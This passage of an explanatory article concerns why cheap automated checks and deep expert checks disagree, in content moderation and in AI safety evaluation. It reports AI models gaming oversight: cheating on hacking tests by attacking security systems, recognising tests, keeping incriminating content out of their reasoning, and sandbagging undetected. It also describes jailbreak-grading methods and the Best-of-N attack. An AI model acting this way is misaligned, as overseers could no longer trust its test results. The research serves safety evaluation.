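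Münch also said that the BKA had forwarded cases to state authorities 16,000 times based on the 2024 reports. That is far fewer than the 106,353 relevant reports, but the rest weren't necessarily false. One case may combine several reports about the same person, as Swedish authorities have noted about their own figures.

A precision of 52% is also high for a search for something so rare, compared with 14% for the example platform's check. But whether scanning is justified also depends on the harm to people whose legal messages reach the police and on what investigators could find by other means.

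The EU exemption that allowed voluntary scanning of private messages expired on 3 April 2026. The BKA had warned of a drastic fall in reports, but Meister found that it still received more than 10,000 a month. These figures don't show what would happen if scanning stopped, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would continue scanning on other legal grounds. The EU has since restored the exemption until 2028, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

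### When human reviewers disagree with each other

The German dispute is largely a disagreement between deep checks. Google's reviewers confirmed more than 99% of its hash matches, while the BKA found only about half of all NCMEC reports relevant because it applied German criminal law. How precise the software appears depends heavily on whose judgement is treated as correct.

Experts who apply the same law can disagree too. Another unit at the BKA assesses reports of online hate and threats. The government told the Bundestag that prosecutors in Hesse have returned 73 of the unit's cases since 2021 because they assessed them differently. That is a small number for a unit that handles thousands of reports a quarter, but it includes only disagreements that led prosecutors to return a case, so it doesn't measure how often two officials would disagree if each assessed the same reports independently.

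Platforms don't always follow an outside reviewer's decision. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* cites figures from User Rights, another EU dispute body, showing that TikTok ended up handling content as User Rights had recommended close to 90% of the time, but Meta did so only about 13% of the time. Meta may have disagreed with the decisions or simply not acted on them, so the 13% doesn't measure agreement. Still, a filter trained on Meta's final decisions could learn a different standard from the one User Rights applies.

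Small human errors matter most when harm is rare. Suppose the example platform had a perfect filter that flagged exactly the 100 harmful items. To score the filter, a reviewer labels all 10,000 items, missing 10% of the harmful ones and marking 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. The reviewer would label 189 items harmful, 90 of them correctly.

Judged against the reviewer's labels, the perfect filter would have a precision of 90% and a sensitivity of 48%. The reviewer would also overestimate the base rate, at 1.9% instead of 1%. A second, independent reviewer could catch many of these mistakes, but not those caused by a misreading of a rule that both reviewers had learned. If the platform retrained its filter to match the labels, the filter would become less accurate even though its measured score would improve.

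## What does disagreement between automated and expert testing reveal about AI models?

AI developers usually test what a model will write or do before releasing it. Automated grading is cheap enough to use on every new model, but few developers can run a laboratory trial for each one.

### Answers that neither refuse nor help

Researchers test whether a model will give dangerous help by sending it forbidden requests, often using a jailbreak, and counting the harmful answers. The share of attempts that succeed is the *attack success rate*. Many early studies measured it by *string matching*, in which software searched each answer for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and counted any answer without one as a successful attack.

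*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that many of these successes were useless to an attacker. Yong and colleagues had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and had printed the start of an answer that looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent and contained no usable information about explosives.

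They then had five people rate 1,361 answers produced with 17 jailbreaks, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). The table compares four automated graders with those ratings. A positive average error means the grader overstated harm. The last column shows how closely each grader's ranking of the jailbreaks used on one model matched the human ranking, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

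| Grader | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| string matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, a language model with a scoring guide | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The published errors imply that people scored only about a quarter of the answers above zero, and that string matching counted nearly two-thirds of the rest as successful attacks. String matching also tended to rank weaker jailbreaks above stronger ones.

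Souly and colleagues traced much of the problem to a side effect of jailbreaks. The ones that best overcame refusals also tended to make models less capable. They tested this on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers forbidden requests anyway, and its answers got worse under those jailbreaks. GPT-4o also did worse on ordinary exam questions when they wrapped the questions in the same jailbreaks. StrongREJECT therefore scores both willingness and quality:

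score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two quality ratings run from 0 to 1. If the model complies but its answer is worthless, the answer gets the same score as a refusal.

### Similar agreement, opposite errors

Most researchers now use a language model as the judge and compare a sample of its verdicts with human verdicts. Three papers that report such comparisons are *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests leading models against jailbreaks; *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that process audio; and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which presents a training method.

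| Study | Answers people checked | Agreement | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 600 | 89% | 23.6% | 2.3% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 91% | 1.6% | 13.7% |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 200 | 93% | 11.6% | 1.1% |

The agreement rates are similar, but the second judge mostly raised false alarms while the other two mostly missed harm. The false alarms in *SARSteer* came from safe answers that mentioned a dangerous topic.

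Whether the automated judge overstates or understates an attack success rate also depends on how often attacks work. At the error rates in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a true success rate of 1% would appear as 3%, while 50% would appear as 39%. The judge would therefore make the safest models look worse and the least safe ones look better. It also missed 33% of harmful answers about biology but 11% of those about cybersecurity. The people who labelled the answers weren't experts in those subjects, so their mistakes may account for part of that difference.

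*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* concludes that its judge understates harm only mildly, but its figures suggest the error could be large. Reviewers found that 1 of 100 flagged answers was harmless and 13 of 100 cleared answers were harmful. If those rates hold when a judge flags 5% of a model's answers, about 17% of the answers are harmful, more than three times the share flagged. The true figure could be lower for a model that rarely gives harmful answers, because fewer of its cleared answers would be harmful.

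People also disagree with each other. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), language-model judges agreed with three human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed among themselves, though on only 80 samples. The results of *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests for harm in mental-health counselling, are harder to interpret. Its judge agreed with two experts on 78–87% of about 90 samples, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33–0.39. The paper describes this as strong alignment. If one verdict was much more common than the others, that could explain the low kappa, but it would also make the high raw agreement less impressive.

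### Why one study found 95% accuracy and another a coin flip

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six graders on two sets of answers that people had labelled. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels on 92% of the first set and 95% of the second. HarmBench's classifier matched them on 88% of the first. Graders that prompted a language model for a single verdict did worse, even though all the language-model graders used the same underlying model.

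*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four graders, including the same HarmBench classifier, on answers from four open models under attack. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the graders did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on answers to undisguised requests was 45% for one model and 58% for another. Changing the score at which a grader flags an answer didn't solve the problem.

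The way the team chose the answers probably explains part of the coin-flip result. People labelled 6,642 answers, all of which a StrongREJECT classifier had already flagged, and this removed most of the easy cases. Suppose the example platform had a second check that made exactly the same mistakes as its first. Both would be right on about 95% of the 10,000 items. But the second check would flag the same 575 items as the first, so on a balanced sample of those it would be right only half the time. The coin-flip result is therefore good evidence that safety graders share mistakes, but much weaker evidence about their accuracy on a model's answers in general.

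The two studies also used different definitions of harm. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its malicious code wouldn't run. A grader that looks for useful help would disagree with them on such answers, even if it applied its own standard correctly.

Mu's high accuracies also need a baseline for comparison. In the second set, only 73 of the 330 answers were successful attacks, so a grader that called every attack a failure would be right 78% of the time. One single-verdict grader had an accuracy of 85.5% but a precision of only 64.7%.

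Shared mistakes matter most when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, can send up to 10,000 variations of a request and keep the answer a judge rates most harmful. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, and its errors are independent. With all 10,000 attempts, Best-of-N would still appear to succeed on about 63% of requests against a model that never gives harmful help. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest once the team corrected for the judge's precision. Using several judges didn't fix this, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same mistake.

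### Changes of style that mislead judges

Even a change of writing style can affect an automated judge's verdicts. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 answers as stories, and a human check confirmed that the rewritten answers were as harmful or harmless as before. The HarmBench judge missed 36% of the harmful answers after the rewrite, up from 12%, and WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%. LLaMA Guard missed no more than before but raised a few more false alarms. The sample had only 50 harmful answers, so HarmBench's increase amounts to 12 extra misses.

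Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 AI judges two copies of the same answer, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time, although both contained the same harmful text. When judges compared answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the answers changed it by up to 29 points. Panels of judges were less affected by such changes, but still affected. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

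A comparison between models can be more reliable than either model's own rate, as with OpenAI's deception monitor. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer from retrieved documents, agreement (kappa) between pairs of automated safety judges was between 0.47 and 0.66, but the judges generally agreed on average trends. The comparison becomes unreliable if one model apologises more than the other or writes in a style that the judge handles badly.

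### High scores on a biology test, little measured help in a laboratory

Even perfect grading can't show whether an answer would help someone carry out a dangerous task. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) asks about laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments. Human experts scored only 21.1% on its text-only questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models already outscored experts on biology tests of this kind by 2025, and reports a trial of whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory.

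The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers (77 people). Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

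Four people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Several things could explain why high test scores didn't lead to a clear advantage.

One explanation is that written tests measure knowledge, while laboratory work also requires manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show technique. But the models seem to have helped most with growing cells, which requires careful handling. They helped less with cloning, in which participants had to choose and assemble pieces of DNA, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. A lack of manual skill can't explain those mistakes, and the models' test scores might have led people to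 expect them to solve this problem.

Beginners may also have used the models poorly. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, but this is only weak evidence against poor use as an explanation, since people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

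The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but far fewer people finished. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting that effect. The results are compatible with anything from a large reduction in completion to a 2.6-fold increase. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

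The trial also used older models, so it can't show how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help. Participants started with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks.

The small number of people who finished is enough to explain why the trial found no significant difference in completion. The bad cloning advice is better evidence of a real gap between test scores and practical help. The mid-2025 models most likely still gave a modest benefit, which neither the test scores nor the completion rates alone would have shown.

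### Two levels of testing at OpenAI

OpenAI uses two kinds of tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, which its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls *scalable evaluations* and *deep dives*. Scalable evaluations are automated tests with preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. Deep dives are slower investigations, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that automated tests have to keep up with more frequent improvements to models.

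Every model the framework covers goes through the automated tests before release. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. The group can decide whether the model has reached a threshold or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

If the scores stay below their thresholds, the group can clear the model without a deep dive. As with cleared items on the example platform, OpenAI might then never discover a danger that the automated tests missed. The framework also mentions periodic deep dives to validate those tests, but these could reveal misses only if OpenAI sometimes runs them on models with low scores.

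If the two levels disagree, the framework calls for a judgement based on all the evidence, including how sound each test is, rather than letting either level automatically overrule the other.

In 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as having "High" biological capability as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. A model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which was under way when OpenAI released GPT-5, tested a similar question, since its comparison group had the internet but no language models. It found no significant difference in completion between the groups.

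That result doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong. GPT-5 was available for only part of the trial, which couldn't rule out a substantial benefit anyway. OpenAI also had to decide months before the results came out. Unnecessary safeguards would block some legitimate work, while missing a real danger could lead to many deaths, so the precaution was reasonable. But a High rating made as a precaution isn't evidence that the model has actually helped a novice.

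In 2026, the automated and expert tests of GPT-6 Astra agreed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. On that test, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

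OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", its highest level for cyber capability, having earlier announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out this level. The expert tests deserve more weight than the perfect score, because one way to meet the definition of Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in real, well-protected systems. However, the definition specifies "many" such systems, and OpenAI described only two targets in the expert tests, so the rating required some extrapolation. This seems justified given how serious those two attacks were.

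### When a model recognises a test

An artificial test and a realistic one can give different results even if every grade is correct, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an AI agent misbehaves in 1% of real tasks. If it recognises 90% of test tasks and behaves well in all of those, a perfect grader would find misbehaviour in only about 0.1% of test tasks.

In its system card for Astra, OpenAI lists the model's awareness of being evaluated as a limitation of the alignment results, which concern whether the model stays within its instructions and safety restrictions. OpenAI also looks for *metagaming*, in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. This reasoning doesn't always change what the model does. When the model acts on it in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result, OpenAI calls this *oversight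 gaming*. Searching the written reasoning misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it.

Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by different amounts in two tests. In the first, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. In the second, a more realistic simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The difference may be larger in the first test because Astra improved more on that particular behaviour, or because it recognised that the opportunity to cheat was a test. OpenAI later added to the card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

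Fewer flags could also mean that misbehaviour has become harder to detect. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so a monitor that relies on it might miss more misbehaviour.

A model may also hide its abilities by *sandbagging*, which means performing differently in a test than in real conditions, for example by deliberately doing badly. The framework's remedy is to find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging, or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection. Although this is not evidence that Astra tends to do so unprompted, it makes low automated scores a weaker reason to skip a deep dive.

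## How can the cause of a disagreement be found?

To find the cause of a systematic disagreement, an investigator can change one thing about a check, rerun it on the same items and see which verdicts change. The six common causes have different signs and require different tests.

| Cause | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Badly placed threshold | disputed items score close to the threshold | move the threshold and recount both kinds of error |
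| Different questions | each verdict is right by its own definition | give both checks the same written question |
| Missing context | the deep check's reasons cite material that the cheap check never received | give the cheap check that material |
| Blind spot | misses share a topic, format or language | add a third check that works in another way |
| Deliberate evasion | misses cluster by author and date | remove the suspected disguise and rerun the cheap check |
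| Error in the deep check | deep checkers disagree with each other | repeat the deep check without revealing the first verdict |

Evidence for one cause doesn't rule out others. The investigator should also rerun both checks unchanged, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same item. If a verdict flips on an unchanged rerun, then a flip after the investigator changes something is only weak evidence that the change caused it.

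### Changing one thing at a time

The drawback of lowering a threshold can be measured by the number of false alarms it adds for each extra harmful item it catches. If the 20 harmful items that the example platform's cheap check misses all score just below the threshold, lowering it slightly would catch them with few added false alarms. If they score as low as ordinary harmless items, a threshold that caught them would flag much of the platform's content, so the cause must be something other than the threshold.

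Two checks can measure different things even when both use the labels "safe" and "harmful". *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety filters in Southeast Asian languages, found that filters were more likely to call a reply harmful when the request was harmful, whether or not the reply itself was. A reviewer who judged only the reply would disagree with them. Running the filter on replies alone shows how much its labels depend on the request.

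*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested for missing context on a large scale. Three language-model judges looked for errors in text, with and without the source material. On one benchmark, the source raised the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 50% is chance) from 57–59% to 78–80%. The most expensive judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it. Buying a better judge would therefore have done little to fix these errors.

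Irrelevant extra text can also change a verdict. In another of their experiments, a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A fair test therefore needs a control run with unrelated material.

If none of these changes explains a set of misses, a third check can help, provided it uses different evidence. For example, if the first two checks only read a program's code, the third could run the program. If the third check usually agrees with the expensive one, the cheap check probably fails to detect some type of problem.

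Looking at how the misses cluster helps distinguish an accidental blind spot from deliberate evasion. Misses concentrated in one language suggest that the check handles that language badly, while misses from a few accounts in one week suggest that someone has found a way past it. Each group's share of the misses has to be compared with its share of all items. If one author uploads 30% of all items, about six of the 20 misses would come from that author by chance. Trying enough groupings will also produce a cluster by chance, so a suspected cluster needs confirmation on new items.

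### One disputed answer

An example from the study by Kumar and colleagues shows how the tests fit together. It involves a factual error rather than a safety violation, but the steps are the same. A user asked what it typically costs to add a storey to a house. The AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it couldn't determine the cost from them. Human annotators, who served as the deep check, marked this reply as contradicting the passages. A language-model judge that read only the reply found nothing wrong.

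The judge gave the same verdict in three runs, so random variation is an unlikely cause. A lower threshold probably wouldn't have helped, since a fluent refusal to guess looks like good behaviour. When Kumar and colleagues added the three passages, the judge flagged the reply and quoted a range of $100–$300 per square foot. This points strongly to missing context. It also counts against a blind spot, because the judge could recognise the error once it had the evidence.

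Two other causes still need testing: different standards and annotator error. The quoted range is a price per square foot, so someone who thought the user wanted a total could defend the reply. Asking the annotators and the judge whether a price per square foot counts as an answer would show whether their standards differed. The judge's change of verdict supports the annotators, but a new annotator who knew neither verdict would provide better evidence. Evasion is implausible because nobody wrote the reply to get past the judge.

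### Testing the deep check

Suppose the example platform looks for misses by running its deep check, which has a specificity of 99%, on all 9,425 cleared items. The deep check will wrongly flag about 94 of the 9,405 harmless items. Even if it also flags all 20 harmful ones, 82% of its flags will be false. If the platform believed every flag, it would conclude that its cheap check catches about 40% of harmful items, when the true figure is 80%.

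Walter and Irwig, who reviewed methods for evaluating medical tests, say it is tempting to assume that a senior clinician is always right. This assumption biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Safety labels can also be unreliable. *GLiGuard* (2026) reported that, in an inspected subset of its safety classifier's apparent errors, a substantial share came from ambiguous or arguably incorrect reference labels.

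A second deep check of the platform's 114 discoveries would leave only about one of the 94 false ones if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, but all 94 could remain if both reviewers had misread the same rule.

The second reviewer shouldn't know the earlier verdicts. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 people label the themes of quotations from community discussions, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. People tended to adopt the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. The suggestions also made people more confident, but didn't make them faster. When the team used the assisted labels to score the model, its measured performance rose significantly.

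Themes are open to interpretation, so the effect could be smaller for clear-cut violations. But it also occurs in less subjective tasks. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected an AI system's labels on tables of emissions data, and those with a favourable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected.

A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers trust a check too much. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers of AI-generated video adverts accepted 75% of an automated judge's findings about the product. The judge's precision was 46% on a blind set of scenes, which people had labelled without seeing its output. However, it flagged 70% of scenes in the review round and 47% in the blind set, so defects were probably more common in the review round. If it caught nearly every defect and had the same error rates on both sets, its precision in the review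 round would have been about 80%. Reviewers may have trusted the judge too much, but the 75% can be explained without that. Blind labels for the scenes in the review round would have settled the question. Hiding the findings also cut the median review time from 4.1 minutes to 2.9.

Rechecking only the disputed items with a third check can help find the cause of a disagreement, but it is a poor way to measure accuracy. Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis, and the systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. The bias arises because items that both checks got wrong are not disputed, so they are never rechecked.

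Suppose the platform has two independent checks, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and sends every disagreement to a third check that is always right. The first two would still agree on about 25 false alarms and four misses. Each check would therefore appear to have a sensitivity of 87% instead of 80%, and a precision of 18% instead of 14%. To correct this, the platform also needs to send the third check a random sample of the items on which the first two agree.

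### Estimating accuracy without a reference standard

Sometimes no check is reliable enough to serve as the reference standard. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that researchers can still estimate the accuracy of two medical tests from their pattern of agreement, if people in two populations with different disease rates take both tests.

Each population gives four counts, for people who test positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four add up to a known total, so only three are independent, and two populations give six. There are also six unknowns, namely the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the base rate in each population. If *p* is a population's base rate, and Se and Sp stand for sensitivity and specificity, the expected share with two positive results is:

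both positive = *p* × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

Similar equations describe the other counts, and solving them together gives the six unknowns. Roughly, disagreements in the low-rate population mostly reveal false alarms, while those in the high-rate population give more information about misses.

The method makes two strong assumptions. Each test must be equally accurate in both populations, and the tests' errors must be independent. Independence means that, among people with the disease, a miss by one test doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. The same must hold for false alarms among healthy people.

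Hui and Walter's example used results from two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. These rates are close to the estimates, but the patients came from the same sanatorium research, and because they all had tuberculosis, the comparison couldn't check the false-alarm rates. Two skin tests may also fail on the same people. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

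The example platform could use new and established accounts as its two populations. Suppose new accounts post 2,000 items, of which 80 are harmful, and established accounts post 8,000, of which 20 are harmful. The deep check has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. If errors are independent, the platform should expect these counts:

| | New accounts | Established accounts |
|---|---|---|
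| Both checks flag | 59 | 18 |
| Only the cheap check flags | 101 | 397 |
| Only the deep check flags | 33 | 79 |
| Neither flags | 1,807 | 7,506 |

From these eight numbers, the method recovers both checks' error rates and the total of 100 harmful items, apart from rounding. Real counts also vary by chance, which matters a lot when harm is rare. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which planned a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, simulated the method with 50,000 samples. The method could estimate a specificity of 99.9% only to within about 0.4 percentage points, four times the false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

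With three or more checks, one population can be enough. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gave a method for estimating each rater's error rates without knowing the true answers. It starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater disagrees with them. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the answers settle. Researchers now apply this method to panels of language-model judges. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes, the method assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed.

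### When checks share mistakes

Shared errors can badly distort these methods' estimates. Suppose half of the deep check's false alarms fall on items that the cheap check also wrongly flags, when only 5% would by chance. The Hui–Walter method would then treat the shared false alarms as evidence of real harm, estimating 166 harmful items on the platform instead of 100 and putting the deep check's specificity at 99.6% instead of 99%. These wrong estimates would fit all the counts perfectly, so the platform could not detect the error from the counts alone.

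Testing more groups of people doesn't solve this. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, a study of Covid tests, used three groups, which gives nine counts for seven unknowns. It then added two terms for shared errors. A third group can show that a test's accuracy varies between groups. But if shared errors are equally common in every group, models with and without them can fit the counts equally well, so the answer depends on assumptions from outside the data.

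Language models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the accuracy of the models being judged.

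In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how much independent information a panel of judges provides. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, then:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The reference standard was the majority view of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another, so some of these "errors" may be matters of interpretation. But on a task with definite right answers, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes. Dawid and Skene's method did no better than a majority vote on three of four datasets.

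Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checks make the same mistake. If they miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of harmful items and their misses have a correlation of *r*:

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

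On the example platform, suppose two checks each miss 20 of the 100 harmful items. If their misses are independent, four items would get past both checks. If their misses have a correlation of 0.36, about ten would. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that number to about eight. Halving the second check's miss rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to about six.

Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. They used 15 open models and inferred each verdict from the model's internal activity. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in pairs from the same family and 8.9% in pairs from different families. When they inferred verdicts by another method, this difference was just as small but in the opposite direction.

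Researchers can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both claims, they are both wrong about the same one. After the team corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test caught 30–78% of the shared errors in their ordinary answers, depending on the dataset. The test misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

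If two checks answer the same yes-or-no question differently, one of them is wrong. The platform's original checks disagree on 515 of 10,000 items, so at least one of them must be wrong on 258 or more, which makes its accuracy at most about 97.4%. Perfect agreement sets no such limit, because both checks could be wrong about the same items. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the reasoning about disagreement to larger panels. Its alarm goes off only when at least one judge must be below a required standard, though it doesn't identify which one.

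### When a change over time deserves attention

Suppose the rate of disagreement between a platform's checks rises from 5% to 7%. It first has to rule out chance. For an 80% probability of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each period needs about this many items that have gone through both checks:

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

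For 5% and 7%, that is about 2,200 items per period. With 300, the platform could reliably detect only a rise to about 11%.

A weekly review can realistically cover a sample of about 300. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service where people relabel about 300 automatically written explanations each week. The LLM judge fails the review if it scores more than two standard deviations below the average human rater. The permitted gap widens when people disagree more among themselves, so a batch of hard items is less likely to cause a false alarm.

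Testing too often creates false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applied a standard significance test to the gap between a judge and human labels after every new observation. The test raised an alarm in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed, because each extra test added another chance that random variation would look significant. A team can avoid this by fixing its testing dates in advance or using a statistical method designed for continuous monitoring.

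A real rise in disagreement can come from a new version of the judge. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus as reviewers of 183 randomly chosen research papers. The share of papers the later version would accept was 52 percentage points lower. Between versions of Gemini, the share fell by 53 points on 60 papers. Random variation can't explain these falls, because rerunning a version changed the verdict on no more than five papers.

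Li had the current judge repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labeled items to tell whether the judge or the product had changed. The items and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. After a switch between two Gemini models, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. But if the product gets worse at about the same time, the method still attributes the change only to the judge, so the team has to check the product again after dealing with the judge.

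A new policy can raise disagreement if reviewers adopt it before anyone updates the cheap check. A change in the mix of items can also raise it. Suppose the checks disagree on 4% of items in one language and 14% in another. If the second language grows from 10% to 30% of uploads, total disagreement rises from 5% to 7%, although neither check has changed. Comparing rates within each language would show that only the mix had changed.

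Separate rates can also reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the overall rate. In Li's simulations, an alarm based on all topics together never detected a decline in just one topic, but monitoring each topic separately detected it with the same budget.

A fall in disagreement may also deserve attention. If a platform starts showing reviewers the cheap check's verdicts, the two checks will probably agree more often even if neither has become more accurate.

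## How should a cheap check and a deep check be run in sequence?

An organisation that uses both checks has to decide which items get the deep check and what happens to the rest. In a *confirmation cascade*, the deep check examines everything the cheap check flags, and all other items pass. TikTok's video router works this way. In a *two-threshold cascade*, the organisation acts at once on items that the cheap check scores very high or very low, and sends only the items in between to the deep check.

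The average cost is the same formula in both designs:

cost per item = cheap cost + escalated share × deep cost

Suppose a cheap check costs the example platform 0.1 cents per item and a deep check costs $1. If the platform runs the deep check only on the 5.75% of items that the cheap check flags, it pays an average of 5.85 cents per item, or $585 for all 10,000. Running the deep check on everything would cost $10,000.

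The saving comes at the price of missed harm. In a confirmation cascade, the platform stops an item only if both checks flag it, so the sensitivities multiply:

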